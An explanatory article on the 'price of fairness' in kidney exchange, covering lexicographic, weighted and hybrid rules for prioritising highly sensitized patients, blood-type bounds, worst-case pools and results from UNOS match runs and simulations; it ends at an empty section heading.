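# John P. Dickerson on the Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange

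## Kidney exchange and the two fairness rules

Kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when each has a living donor who is willing, but medically unable, to give to them. A programme collects these patient-donor pairs, works out which donors could give to which patients, and periodically runs an algorithm that picks a set of swaps, usually one with the most transplants or close to it. Maximizing transplants puts some patients at a disadvantage, especially the highly sensitized, whose antibodies rule out most donors. In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) asked how many transplants a programme loses when it gives those patients priority. They proved that the loss is at most 2/33 in a standard random model, and found that losses on real match data were often zero and occasionally large.

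John P. Dickerson was then a doctoral student in the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, where Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm also worked. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which opened a US national kidney exchange in October 2010, ran the three researchers' code and supplied their data. Dickerson wrote in *Robust Dynamic Optimization with Application to Kidney Exchange*, a summary of his doctoral work, that the exchange included 133 hospitals, roughly 58% of US transplant centres. Their work with UNOS helps to explain the paper's practical focus, since they wanted rules that a working exchange could adopt without rebuilding its policy or its software.

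### Pairs, cycles and chains

About 40% of living donors are incompatible with the person they hope to help, according to Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. Blood type is one reason. Patients with type AB blood can take a kidney from a donor of any blood type, those with type A or B can take one from their own type or type O, and those with type O can take one only from type O. So a man with type A blood cannot donate to his type O wife, though his kidney would suit many strangers.

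The other barrier is tissue type. A patient may have antibodies against proteins on the donor's cells, which would attack the new organ. These antibodies commonly develop after a pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant. Laboratories check for them with a crossmatch, a test of the patient's blood against the donor's. A positive result normally rules out the transplant, even if the blood types are compatible.

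In the simplest exchange, two pairs trade, with each donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can trade in a loop, with the first donor giving to the second patient, the second to the third, and the third to the first. These loops are called cycles. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at once, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney might back out, leaving another pair that has given a kidney and received none. A three-way cycle therefore needs six simultaneous operations. A late illness or an unexpected positive crossmatch can also cancel the whole cycle. For these reasons, UNOS and many other programmes limit cycles to three pairs.

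The transplants in a chain do not have to happen simultaneously. A chain starts with a non-directed donor, who offers a kidney but has no patient of their own in the pool. The first patient receives that kidney, the first patient's donor gives to a second patient, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so if a donor withdraws halfway, the chain stops, but no pair further along has given up a kidney. Barkel and colleagues mention an early chain of ten transplants that ran over eight months from one non-directed donor. Most programmes still limit the length of chains, though less strictly than cycles, because the later transplants in a long planned chain are the most likely to fall through.

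The algorithm represents the pool as a directed graph. Each patient-donor pair and each non-directed donor is a point (a vertex). An arrow (an edge) runs from one vertex to another if the donor at the first could give to the patient at the second. Each edge has a weight, the value that the programme puts on that transplant. A matching is a set of cycles and chains in which no vertex appears twice, since nobody can give two kidneys. If every weight is 1, a matching's total weight is the number of transplants. These graphs are fairly small and sparse. Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues (2016), in *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange*, reported that UNOS match runs up to January 2016 averaged 231 pairs, two non-directed donors and 5,021 edges, fewer than a tenth of the possible edges.

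### Who gets passed over

Programmes measure sensitization with the Calculated Panel Reactive Antibody (CPRA) score, which estimates the percentage of donors whose tissue a patient would reject. A patient with a CPRA of 95 could accept a kidney from about one donor in twenty, before blood type rules out more. UNOS counted patients as highly sensitized from a CPRA of 80, a cut-off set by convention. A 2026 review, *Highly sensitized kidney transplant candidates*, notes that no single definition of "highly sensitized" suffices, and that the score depends on which antigens a laboratory lists as unacceptable, for which there is no universal protocol.

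In the graph, a patient with a high CPRA has few incoming edges. For example, suppose pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle. A fourth patient is highly sensitized and can accept a kidney only from donor 1, while her own donor could give to patient 1. The programme can carry out either the three-way cycle or a swap between pairs 1 and 4, but not both, because each uses pair 1. An algorithm that maximizes transplants chooses the cycle because it yields three transplants instead of two. The one donor who could have helped patient 4 then leaves the pool, while she stays in it and can be passed over again at the next match run.

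In 2014 Dickerson and his co-authors reported that highly sensitized patients made up roughly 17% of adults on the US waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys and roughly 60% of the UNOS exchange pool. Their median wait for a kidney was about three times as long as that of less sensitized patients. Part of the gap between 17% and 60% probably arises because patients who are incompatible with most donors are likely to be incompatible with their own, and so to need an exchange. The rest may well arise because easier-to-match patients leave the pool sooner, so highly sensitized patients accumulate.

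The waiting-list share is now lower. *European Consensus on the Management of Sensitized Kidney Transplant Recipients*, a structured survey of specialists, cites US data for 2024 showing that 11% of candidates had a CPRA above 80% and 5% had one above 98%. The older figure may use a different cut-off, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The list has meanwhile grown. In 2012, 34,837 people joined it, and in 2024 OPTN/SRTR, the US transplant network and its scientific registry, recorded 49,249 new adult candidates. In the exchange pool, the share had hardly changed by 2018, when lecture slides by Dickerson (2018) still put it above 60%.

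### The price of fairness

To say what priority for these patients costs, one needs a yardstick that does not already favour them. Let u(M) be the ordinary utility of a matching M, the sum of its edge weights with no bonus for anyone. Let M* be the efficient matching, the one with the greatest u, and let M_f be the matching that some fairness rule selects. The price of fairness is

    (u(M*) − u(M_f)) / u(M*)

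A price of 0 means that the fair matching is worth as much as the efficient one, and a price of 1 means that the fair matching is worth nothing. In their 2014 paper, Dickerson and his co-authors credited the measure to Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, who introduced it under this name in 2011 for the division of resources in general, and to Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, who had arrived at essentially the same concept in 2009. The new step was to apply it to kidney exchange.

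The formula takes the weights as given, so the meaning of a price depends on them. UNOS used a points system, so a 10% loss in utility need not be a 10% loss in transplants. The price also leaves out whatever highly sensitized patients gain, so a reader would also want to know how many more of them get a kidney.

### A floor or a bonus

Dickerson and his co-authors offered two ways to favour highly sensitized patients. Both start from the same integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each permitted cycle or chain c has a variable x_c, equal to 1 if the programme carries c out and 0 if it does not. Write |c| for the number of transplants in c. With all weights equal to 1, the efficient matching solves

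    maximize    Σ |c| · x_c
    subject to  Σ x_c ≤ 1 over all c that contain v, for every vertex v
                x_c = 0 or 1 for every c

The lexicographic rule adds a floor. Let h(c) be the number of highly sensitized patients in c. The programme first solves the problem with h(c) in place of |c|, which gives H, the largest number of highly sensitized patients that any matching could serve. It then solves the original problem again with one more constraint:

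    Σ h(c) · x_c ≥ α · H

Here α lies between 0 and 1. The rule is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. At α = 1, the rule maximizes the number of highly sensitized patients matched and uses the total only to break ties. At lower values, it selects the matching with the highest total among those that meet the floor for highly sensitized patients.

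In its basic version, the original paper defines α as a share of all highly sensitized pairs in the pool, including those no matching could reach. However, its experiments with α = 1 maximize the number of these pairs served, and its version for uncertain transplants defines α as a share of the achievable maximum. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) later used this second definition in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, and α has the same meaning here.

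The weighted rule adds no constraint. It changes the weights instead:

    new weight = (1 + β) · old weight   if the edge ends at a highly sensitized patient
    new weight = old weight             otherwise

The programme then maximizes the new total. At β = 0.5, a transplant to a highly sensitized patient counts 1.5 times as much as before. UNOS already gave such patients extra points, on a scale set by a committee of doctors and policymakers, and Dickerson and his coauthors presented their rule as generalizing that practice. The price of fairness is still calculated with the old weights, so the bonus affects which matching is chosen but does not inflate its score.

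Both rules can be applied when planned transplants may fail, as many do. Barkel and colleagues report that about 69% of the transplants selected in the UK's national programme between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. To account for failures, the algorithm maximizes the expected number of transplants, and the floor applies to the expected number for highly sensitized patients. Failures reduce this number more for a cycle than for a chain of the same length, because one failed edge cancels the whole cycle, while a chain keeps the transplants before the first failure. If each edge succeeds with probability one half, a three-way cycle yields 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 expected transplants, and a chain of three yields 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

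### One pool under both rules

A hypothetical pool allows two matchings, and every transplant has weight 1. One matching serves eight easy-to-match patients and two highly sensitized patients, for a total of ten. The other serves four of each, for a total of eight. The first matching is efficient, and the price of choosing the second is (10 − 8) / 10, or 20%.

| | Ten-transplant matching | Eight-transplant matching |
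|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-match patients | 8 | 4 |
| Highly sensitized patients | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the achievable maximum, H = 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted value at β = 0.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Weighted value at β = 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Weighted value at β = 2 | 14 | 16 |

Under the lexicographic rule with α = 1, a matching must include four highly sensitized patients, and only the eight-transplant matching does. At α = 0.5 the minimum is two, which both matchings meet, so the rule selects the larger one. For any α above 0.5, two patients are no longer enough, and the rule selects the smaller matching again. Under the weighted rule, the larger matching has a value of 10 + 2β and the smaller has a value of 8 + 4β, so the rule selects the smaller one when β exceeds 1.

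As α or β rises in this pool, the price of fairness stays at zero and then jumps to 20%, because no matching has a price in between. A policymaker who wanted a price of 5%, for example, could not get it at any setting. Larger pools offer more matchings and so smaller jumps, but the price still changes in steps.

The two parameters also control different things. With equal weights, a bonus of β lets the rule give up at most 1 + β easy-to-match patients for each additional highly sensitized one. In the example, the second matching serves four fewer easy-to-match patients and two more highly sensitized ones, a rate of two to one, so β = 1 is the tipping point. The floor guarantees that a share of the achievable number of highly sensitized patients will be served, which the bonus does not, but it doesn't limit how many easy-to-match patients are given up for each one gained. If the first matching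 had served eighty easy-to-match patients instead of eight, α = 1 would still have selected the second, whereas the weighted rule would have needed a β above 37. Neither rule directly limits the loss, and McElfresh and Dickerson later built a hybrid rule to do so.

Both rules can help highly sensitized patients without reducing the total number of transplants, in which case the price of fairness is zero. If several matchings tie for the most transplants, a very small β is enough to select the one with the most highly sensitized patients.

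### Why the floor was harder to compute

The floor was the harder rule for the software of 2014 to handle, although it adds only one line to the program. Finding the largest matching is easy if cycles may have only two pairs, or if cycles and chains may have any length. With a cap of three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in reasonable time. The program also needs a separate variable for each possible cycle and chain, and an early attempt to write it out in full ran out of memory at 1,000 pairs.

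David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Sandholm had got round this in 2007 with a method called branch and price, and UNOS used an implementation of their solver. The solver starts with a small selection of cycles and solves a relaxed problem in which it may choose part of a cycle, such as half of it. The solution gives every vertex a number, roughly the amount by which the total would rise if the vertex could be used once more. The solver then looks for omitted cycles whose edge weights add up to more than the sum of their vertices' numbers. Such a cycle has a positive price and might improve the solution, so the solver adds it and repeats the process. When no such cycles remain, the relaxed problem is solved. If some cycles are still only partly chosen, the solver splits the problem into cases (the branching) and continues in each.

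A solver needs to find positive-price cycles quickly. The 2007 solver did this by following edges from vertex to vertex and keeping a running total. Dickerson and colleagues reported that a floor on the whole matching broke the structure this search relied on, so finding a positive-price cycle required a separate integer program at every step. With reweighting, a programme could change the edge weights beforehand and run the existing solver unchanged. Dickerson and colleagues gave this as their reason for devising a second rule.

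The obstacle may have had more to do with that particular solver than with floors themselves. In the relaxed problem, the floor has its own number, which enters a cycle's price once for each highly sensitized patient in the cycle. The price is still a sum over patients, so a search along the edges could in principle handle it when transplants are certain. With equal weights, the floor then acts inside each relaxed problem just as a bonus would, and the solver finds the bonus size that the floor requires. The difficulty was speed and scale, since the authors did compute the lexicographic rule for their experiments, on pools of up to a few hundred pairs.

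Later solvers made the question less pressing. The 2016 formulation by Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues keeps one variable per cycle but describes chains by their edges, with a variable for each edge at each position it could occupy in a chain. Long chains no longer make the number of variables explode. With cycles capped at three, the full program for a pool of UNOS's size fits in memory, so a standard solver can handle it all at once, including extra constraints. The formulation solved real match runs from the US and the UK within seconds, and on pools of that size it tended to outperform its branch-and-price version. Dickerson and colleagues noted that their models could support objectives ranked in order of priority, but their extension to failing transplants requires every edge to have the same chance of failure.

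McElfresh and Dickerson then used this formulation to apply the lexicographic rule as an added constraint in 314 UNOS match runs. In tests by Barkel and colleagues, the newest versions of branch and price are the fastest publicly available methods when all transplants count equally. Many programmes now routinely optimize several objectives in sequence, holding each at its best value while they optimize the next, which works the same way as a floor at α = 1.

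## What the proofs show

A programme can calculate the price of fairness in any one match run by comparing the matchings with and without the fairness rule. To predict the price in general, it needs a model of how pools arise. Proposition 1 of the 2014 paper assumes a large random pool with blood types, two levels of sensitization and no chains. In that pool, the strictest lexicographic rule, with α = 1, reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%.

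Dickerson and colleagues chose the strictest rule, α = 1, because they expected any reasonable alternative to have a lower price of fairness. They argued this informally, but when all transplants count equally, it can be proved that neither of their own two rules has a higher price than α = 1. A lower floor permits every matching that α = 1 permits, so the largest permitted matching cannot be smaller. A bonus cannot lead to a smaller matching either, because the matching at α = 1 already includes as many highly sensitized patients as possible, and any smaller matching would have a lower weighted total.

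### Counting blood types

The model comes from *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014), which studies why hospitals keep their easy-to-match pairs out of shared exchanges. Patients and donors have blood types in fixed proportions, and only incompatible pairs enter the pool. Even when blood types are compatible, tissue type rules out a transplant with a fixed probability, which is higher for highly sensitized patients. The average of this probability is denoted p.

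The model is easier to analyze when the pool is large. Suppose that any pair in one large group can swap with any pair in another with some fixed probability, however small. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that almost every such random graph has a matching that includes every pair in the smaller group. So as the pool grows, tissue type no longer prevents pairs from finding partners, and the problem reduces to counting the pairs of each blood type.

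Write each pair with the patient's blood type first, so that O-A means an O patient with an A donor. The pairs fall into four kinds:

| Kind of pair | Blood types | Who gets a kidney in the efficient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Over-demanded | A-O, B-O, AB-O, AB-A, AB-B | Everyone |
| Under-demanded | O-A, O-B, O-AB, A-AB, B-AB | Some patients, but none in O-AB pairs |
| Self-demanded | O-O, A-A, B-B, AB-AB | Everyone, by swaps within the same type |
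| Reciprocal | A-B, B-A | Everyone, mostly by swaps between the two types |

An over-demanded pair offers a kidney that more people can use than the one it seeks. The donor and patient have compatible blood types, so the pair enters the pool only if tissue type prevents the transplant, which happens with probability p. Under-demanded pairs always enter because their blood types are incompatible. If p is 0.4, the pool has five O-A pairs for every two A-O pairs, and most O-A patients have to wait.

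In the efficient matching, each over-demanded pair helps match under-demanded pairs. A-O pairs swap with O-A pairs, B-O pairs with O-B pairs, and so on. An AB-O pair can help match two under-demanded pairs. Its O donor gives to the patient in an O-A pair, that pair's A donor gives to the patient in an A-AB pair, and that pair's AB donor gives to the patient in the AB-O pair.

### The one costly group

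At α = 1, the programme has to match as many highly sensitized patients as it can. The efficient matching already includes those in over-demanded, self-demanded and reciprocal pairs. For most under-demanded pairs, the programme only has to change which ones it matches. It has more O-A pairs than it can match, so it can take the highly sensitized ones first without changing the total number of transplants. It can match all of them as long as the highly sensitized share of the pool, s, is no greater than p. The same reasoning applies to O-B, A-AB and B-AB pairs. These choices may break up some three-way cycles that would have absorbed a surplus of A-B or B-A pairs, but the surplus grows more slowly than the pool, so its effect on the price of fairness vanishes as the pool grows.

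O patients with AB donors are the exception. The patient can use only an O kidney, which everyone else can use too, while the donor can donate only to AB patients. An O-AB pair can swap with an AB-O pair, but that breaks up a three-way cycle and leaves two transplants instead of three. The pair can also join a three-way cycle with an AB-A pair and an A-O pair, but that replaces two separate swaps and leaves three transplants instead of four. Either way, the programme does one fewer transplant overall for each highly sensitized O-AB patient who gets a kidney.

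Write μ_O for the share of people with type O blood, and so on. On the scale that the proof uses, the number of highly sensitized O-AB pairs is s·μ_O·μ_AB, which is at most p·μ_O·μ_AB. Dividing by the size of the efficient matching, E, gives the bound:

    price of fairness ≤ p·μ_O·μ_AB / E

    E = p·(2μ_AB·μ_B + 2μ_AB·μ_A + 3μ_AB·μ_O + 2μ_A·μ_O + 2μ_B·μ_O
           + μ_O² + μ_A² + μ_B² + μ_AB²) + 2μ_A·μ_B

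Each term in E corresponds to a type of exchange. The factor of 3 comes from the three-way cycles built around AB-O pairs, the factors of 2 come from two-way swaps, and the squares come from self-demanded pairs. The last term counts the reciprocal pairs. It has no factor of p because these pairs enter the pool regardless of their tissue types.

With US blood-type shares of 0.44 for O, 0.42 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.04 for AB, and with p = 0.4, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.44 × 0.04 = 0.00704. The bracketed term in E is 0.9336, so E is 0.4 × 0.9336 + 0.084 = 0.45744. The bound is 0.00704 / 0.45744, or about 1.5%. Ashlagi and Roth used slightly different US shares (0.48, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.04), which would give about 1.7%.

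Under the proposition's assumptions, 2/33 is the largest value the formula can approach. That requires p = 2/5, a third of people with type O, and two ninths with each of types A, B and AB, which would make AB more than five times as common as it is in the US. The relevant number for the US is 1.5%.

### How well the assumptions fit

The proposition requires s to be at most p, and p to be below 2/5. The UNOS pool was about 60% highly sensitized, so it cannot have met both conditions. If 60% of patients reject at least 80% of donors, the average p is at least 0.48, even if the other patients reject none.

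This mismatch probably matters less than it seems. The limit of 2/5 ensures there are enough A-AB pairs to complete the three-way cycles. Swaps with AB-A pairs use up a fraction p of them, and the rest suffice if μ_O/μ_A is below (1 − p)/p. At p = 2/5 that bound is 3/2, the proposition's limit on how far type O may outnumber type A. In the US the two types are nearly equal, so there are enough A-AB pairs up to about p = 0.49. At p = 0.48, the formula gives 1.6%. For higher values, Dickerson and colleagues remarked that similar results can be derived as long as the probabilities stay constant. This makes sense because, once A-AB and B-AB pairs run short, some AB-O pairs have no three-way cycle to give up and can swap with O-AB pairs without any loss.

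The loss also does not have to grow if s exceeds p. The programme then has highly sensitized O-A patients left over and can put them in the three-way cycles. Breaking up such a cycle to serve an O-AB patient would no longer increase the number of highly sensitized patients served, so even the strictest rule would not require it.

The more serious problem is that the proof assumes a dense pool. The result holds almost surely as the number of pairs goes to infinity, with each probability of compatibility held fixed. Under that assumption, the number of compatible donors grows without limit even for a patient with a CPRA of 99. Real pools are much smaller. In the model with US blood types, p = 0.4 and 231 pairs (the average size of a UNOS match run), about 67 donors would have type O. On average, an O patient with a CPRA of 95 would be compatible with about three of them, and one with a CPRA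 of 99 with fewer than one. Using any of those donors also requires finding a kidney for the donor's own patient.

Ashlagi and Roth warned in a footnote that their limit results describe very highly sensitized patients in real pools less well than they describe the majority. Later theory often keeps the simplification. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025), which derives bounds for a different idea of fairness, describes its constant edge probability as "primarily technical" and acknowledges that real probabilities vary with blood type and sensitization.

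### Adding chains

The 2014 proof also left out non-directed donors, who start the chains that supply many of the transplants in modern exchanges. It was unclear whether including them would raise or lower the bound, because they make every matching larger but also give the programme new ways to reach highly sensitized patients while leaving other patients unmatched.

McElfresh and Dickerson settled the question in the same random model, with cycles and chains of up to three. They examined the forms an efficient matching can take and found four with a price above zero, but the price never exceeds the earlier bound. The price is zero when there is more than one non-directed donor for every eight pairs.

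The O-AB pairs are again the reason. Non-directed donors of types A and B can give to the patients in A-AB and B-AB pairs. If there are enough of these donors, no A-AB or B-AB pairs are left to complete the three-way cycles with AB-O pairs. The AB-O pairs can then swap with O-AB pairs, and non-directed donors of type O can also help O-AB patients.

Few programmes come near that threshold for a zero price. McElfresh and Dickerson say non-directed donors often make up less than 1% of an exchange. So in practice the useful result is that chains do not raise the bound.

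### Pools built to fail

McElfresh and Dickerson also asked how high the price of fairness could be in the worst-case pool. For cycles, their worst case is a graph much like the four-patient example in the previous section. If cycles are capped at L pairs, the graph has one cycle of L easy-to-match pairs, plus one highly sensitized patient whose only possible exchange is a swap with a pair in that cycle. The efficient matching has L transplants. Any floor above zero requires matching the highly sensitized patient, which leaves only two transplants. The price of fairness is therefore (L − 2)/L, or one third at the usual cap of three.

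Chains can raise the price of fairness further. Suppose a non-directed donor can either start a chain of R easy-to-match patients, where R is the chain cap, or give to one highly sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. The fairness floor requires the single transplant, so the price is (R − 1)/R. With a cap of 20, the programme loses 19 of 20 transplants, or 95%. Lowering α does not help, because at most one highly sensitized patient can be matched, and any positive α requires matching that patient.

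The weighted rule makes the same choices if the bonus is large enough. In the cycle graph, the swap is worth 2 + β and the cycle is worth L, so the rule selects the swap when β exceeds L − 2. At L = 3, this requires β above 1. In the chain graph, the single transplant is worth 1 + β and the chain is worth R, so β has to exceed R − 1, which is 19 at a cap of 20. McElfresh and Dickerson showed that without caps, the price can come arbitrarily close to β/(1 + β). Their example has one donor who can start either a chain of highly sensitized patients or a chain of easy-to-match patients almost 1 + β times as long.

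β/(1 + β) is also an upper bound on the price of fairness, although McElfresh and Dickerson concluded that the weighted rule offers no guarantees. The bonus multiplies the value of any matching by at least 1 and at most 1 + β. The matching with the highest value under the new weights must therefore have at least 1/(1 + β) of the efficient matching's value under the old ones. A bonus of 0.1 can reduce that value by at most about 9%, and a bonus of 0.5 by at most a third.

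These worst cases are consistent with the bound of 2/33 because McElfresh and Dickerson showed that a bad pool exists, while Proposition 1 implies that a large random pool is almost never bad. The patients who lose their places in the cycle graph have no other possible donor, but they would have many in a large, dense pool. Ashlagi and Roth found a similar contrast when they required that every hospital get at least as many transplants as it could arrange by itself. With cycles of up to three, this requirement can halve the total in the worst case, but it reduces the total by only about 1% in a large random pool, and most of that loss also comes from swaps between O-AB and AB-O pairs.

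Real pools lie between the two extremes. A sparse pool can easily contain a cluster like the cycle graph, but the proportional loss is smaller when the matching includes other transplants. If seven other transplants go ahead regardless, the programme loses one transplant in ten instead of one in three. The proportional loss is larger in a small match run with few other transplants, and neither theorem shows how often that happens.

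### A rule that limits the loss

McElfresh and Dickerson responded to the worst cases with the hybrid rule, which favours highly sensitized patients only while the two groups fare about equally well. They adapted it from a 2012 proposal by John Hooker and H. Paul Williams. For two people, that proposal favours whoever is worse off if their utilities are within a threshold Δ of each other, and otherwise maximizes the sum of their utilities. The hybrid rule favours a group that the programme names in advance, instead of whoever is worse off.

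Let u_H be the utility that a matching gives to highly sensitized patients, and u_L the utility that it gives to everyone else. The matching's score is

    u_L + u_H − Δ    if u_L is greater than u_H by more than Δ
    2·u_H            if u_L and u_H differ by at most Δ
    u_L + u_H + Δ    if u_H is greater than u_L by more than Δ

The score depends only on highly sensitized patients when the groups are close, and on the total when they are far apart. In the second case, adding or subtracting Δ keeps the score from jumping at the boundary.

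The programme applies the rule in two steps. It first finds the matchings with the highest score. If the two groups are within Δ of each other in some of these, it chooses among those lexicographically, maximizing utility for highly sensitized patients first and then for the others. Otherwise, it may choose any of the highest-scoring matchings.

In the pool from the previous section, one matching serves eight easy-to-match and two highly sensitized patients, and the other serves four of each. In the ten-transplant matching, the numbers served in the two groups differ by six, so its score is 10 − Δ for any Δ below 6. The eight-transplant matching serves both groups equally, so its score is 2 × 4 = 8 for every Δ.

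| | Ten-transplant matching | Eight-transplant matching | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | 9 | 8 | Ten transplants |
| Δ = 3 | 7 | 8 | Eight transplants |

The rule switches at Δ = 2. If the larger matching had served eighty easy-to-match patients instead of eight, the rule would not have switched until Δ = 74.

For two groups, the price of fairness under the hybrid rule is at most 2Δ divided by the efficient matching's utility. The factor of 2 arises because the efficient matching may lose up to Δ from its score, and the selected matching may have up to Δ less utility for easy-to-match patients than for highly sensitized ones. A programme that expects 40 transplants and will accept a 5% loss can set Δ = 1 and be sure of staying within that limit.

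The guarantee is conservative. In the ten-transplant pool, a programme willing to lose 20% would also set Δ = 1 and get the efficient matching, although the fair one loses exactly 20%. The threshold applies to the gap between the groups, not to the loss itself, so patients whom the choice does not affect can change the result. If the pool gains four easy-to-match patients who get kidneys in both matchings, the trade is still four easy-to-match patients for two highly sensitized ones. But at Δ = 3 the scores become 14 − 3 = 11 and 12 − 3 = 9, so the rule now selects the efficient matching.

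Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, raised two other objections to the rule. It needs a fixed order of priority among groups, which many applications lack, and it applies the lexicographic criterion only to matchings that already have the top score. The first has little force here, as they acknowledged, because a kidney exchange can rank its groups beforehand. The second matters more with three or more groups, because those below the top one have no separate priority until the lexicographic step. When there are only two groups, the score already depends on highly sensitized patients alone whenever the groups are close, and that step only breaks ties.

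The hybrid rule does not guarantee a minimum for highly sensitized patients. Suppose the larger matching had served ten easy-to-match patients and no highly sensitized ones. At Δ = 1 its score would still be 9 against 8, and the programme would serve none of the four highly sensitized patients it could have reached. McElfresh and Dickerson left the choice to policymakers, who can use α to guarantee a minimum or Δ to limit the loss. In some pools, policymakers cannot do both. In the original example, no matching serves more than half of the reachable highly sensitized patients at a price below 20%.

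## What match data and simulations show

The proofs cover large, dense pools and pools constructed as worst cases. Real pools are neither, so Dickerson and colleagues tested their rules on the first 73 match runs of the UNOS exchange, held between October 2010 and August 2013. Strict priority for highly sensitized patients caused no loss of efficiency in about half of the runs and a large loss in a few.

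### The first 73 match runs

For each run, the researchers compared the efficient matching with the one that the lexicographic rule selects at α = 1. They capped cycles at three pairs, included chains, and at first assumed that every planned transplant would happen.

| Loss at α = 1 | Average | Worst run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted value, in UNOS points | 2.76% | 19.04% | 4.84% |
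| Match size | 4.09% | 33.33% | 8.18% |
| Number of patients matched | 0.55 | 4 | 1.10 |

The average loss amounts to about one patient in every two runs. The percentages look worse because each run matched somewhat fewer than ten patients on average, so one patient was about a tenth of the total. Even the 33% loss may have involved only one patient, if a two-way swap replaced the run's only three-way cycle, but Dickerson and colleagues did not describe that run.

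The loss was smaller in points than in patients, probably because UNOS already gave highly sensitized patients extra points, which offset part of the loss when they replaced other patients. The loss in points therefore reflects only the move from partial to strict priority, not all the priority these patients received.

### When planned transplants fall through

Most transplants that exchanges planned at the time never happened, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the experiment with failure-aware matching, which counts expected transplants instead of planned ones.

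Dickerson and his coauthors tried two assumptions about how often edges fail. In the first, every edge has a 70% chance of failing. In the second, a quarter of the edges have a failure rate between 0 and 20%, and the rest have one between 80% and 100%. The average failure rate is 70% in both cases, so any difference in the results comes from how the rates are spread across edges.

About half of the runs still lost nothing under either assumption. The worst losses rose to roughly 30% with the constant rate and to nearly 100% with two peaks.

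A small example shows how a run can lose almost all of its expected transplants. Suppose a pair can swap either with another easy-to-match pair or with a highly sensitized patient's pair. With the constant rate, each swap yields 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 expected transplants, so priority does not reduce the total. Now suppose each transplant has a 90% chance of success in the first swap and a 10% chance in the second. The first swap then yields 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 expected transplants and the second yields 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The strict rule still selects the second, because only that swap gives a highly sensitized patient any chance of a kidney (1%), and the price of fairness is almost 99%.

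A programme could avoid such choices by ignoring transplants that are very unlikely to succeed, but it would have to identify them first. In *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson (2018) warned that failure probabilities are extremely difficult to determine and that failure-aware matching is very sensitive to them. They proposed assuming only a limit on how many potential transplants will fail, and choosing the matching that does best in the worst case. The 70% failure rate is also too pessimistic for some programmes, including the UK's, where most selected transplants go ahead.

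### Raising the bonus

For the weighted rule, Dickerson and colleagues raised β from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05. They plotted the average number of highly sensitized patients matched against the average number of all patients matched. As β rose, the rule matched more highly sensitized patients on average, but fewer patients overall.

When transplants are certain, the chart's axes cover about 2.9 to 3.8 highly sensitized patients per run and about 9.3 to 9.9 patients in all. Whatever the bonus, the average run gained at most about one highly sensitized patient and lost at most about 0.6 of a patient overall. Even the smallest bonus, 0.05, changed the result, probably by settling ties in favour of highly sensitized patients. The researchers marked the last change on this curve at β = 3.

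Allowing for failure shrinks all of these numbers. With the constant failure rate, the axis for all patients runs from 0.80 to 0.88 expected transplants per run, so a large percentage loss can be a small fraction of one transplant. With the two-peaked distribution of failure rates, it runs from 2.20 to 2.45. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the total is higher in the second because the algorithm can select the reliable edges. Priority for highly sensitized patients interferes with that selection, which would explain why the price of fairness is higher when success rates vary more.

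### Simulated pools

The same researchers then generated artificial pools, 40 for each size and model, and applied the rule at α = 1. Two of the models are versions of the best-known simulator, by Saidman and colleagues, which includes blood types and three levels of sensitization. One version uses US national data and the other data from the 73 UNOS runs. The third model has no blood types, and highly sensitized patients' edges are sparse, meaning that such a patient has about the same small number of compatible donors even as the pool grows.

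| Pairs in the pool | US data | UNOS data | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.00% | 0.98% |
| 50 | 1.18% | 1.96% | 0.00% |
| 100 | 1.46% | 1.66% | 0.00% |
| 250 | 0.80% | 1.86% | 0.00% |
| 500 | 0.72% | 1.67% | 0.00% |

These averages are close to the 1.5% that the proof gives for US blood types, but some pools lost much more. At 50 pairs in the UNOS version, the standard deviation was 6.69%. Since a loss cannot be negative, an average of 1.96% with that standard deviation implies that at least one of the 40 pools lost roughly a quarter of its total. At 500 pairs the standard deviation was only 0.82%.

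The sparse model has the lowest losses, probably because only its highly sensitized patients are short of donors. Everyone else has more possible partners as the pool grows, so a pair that loses its partner to a highly sensitized patient can usually find another.

In real pools, easy-to-match pairs have few alternatives too. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) compared two sets of pools, each pool with 200 pairs and ten non-directed donors. One set was sampled from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, another US exchange, and the other was generated from summary statistics on blood types and antibodies. The generated pools averaged 9,213 edges, or possible transplants, nearly four times the 2,426 in the sampled pools. A simulator can therefore reproduce a programme's mix of patients and still give them many more possible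 transplants than they have in practice. In an appendix to their preprint, McElfresh and Dickerson found much lower losses in simulated pools of 64 and 128 vertices than in real UNOS pools, and noted that the simulated pools were typically denser.

UNOS runs were also small, so a single conflict between patients could cost a large share of the total.

The 2014 simulations measured only the loss. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* reports the benefit, using 100 simulated pools of 100 pairs each. Giving highly sensitized patients priority raised the share of them in the chosen matching. Only 10% of the simulated patients were highly sensitized, though, compared with about 60% in the UNOS pool.

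### The hybrid rule on 314 exchanges

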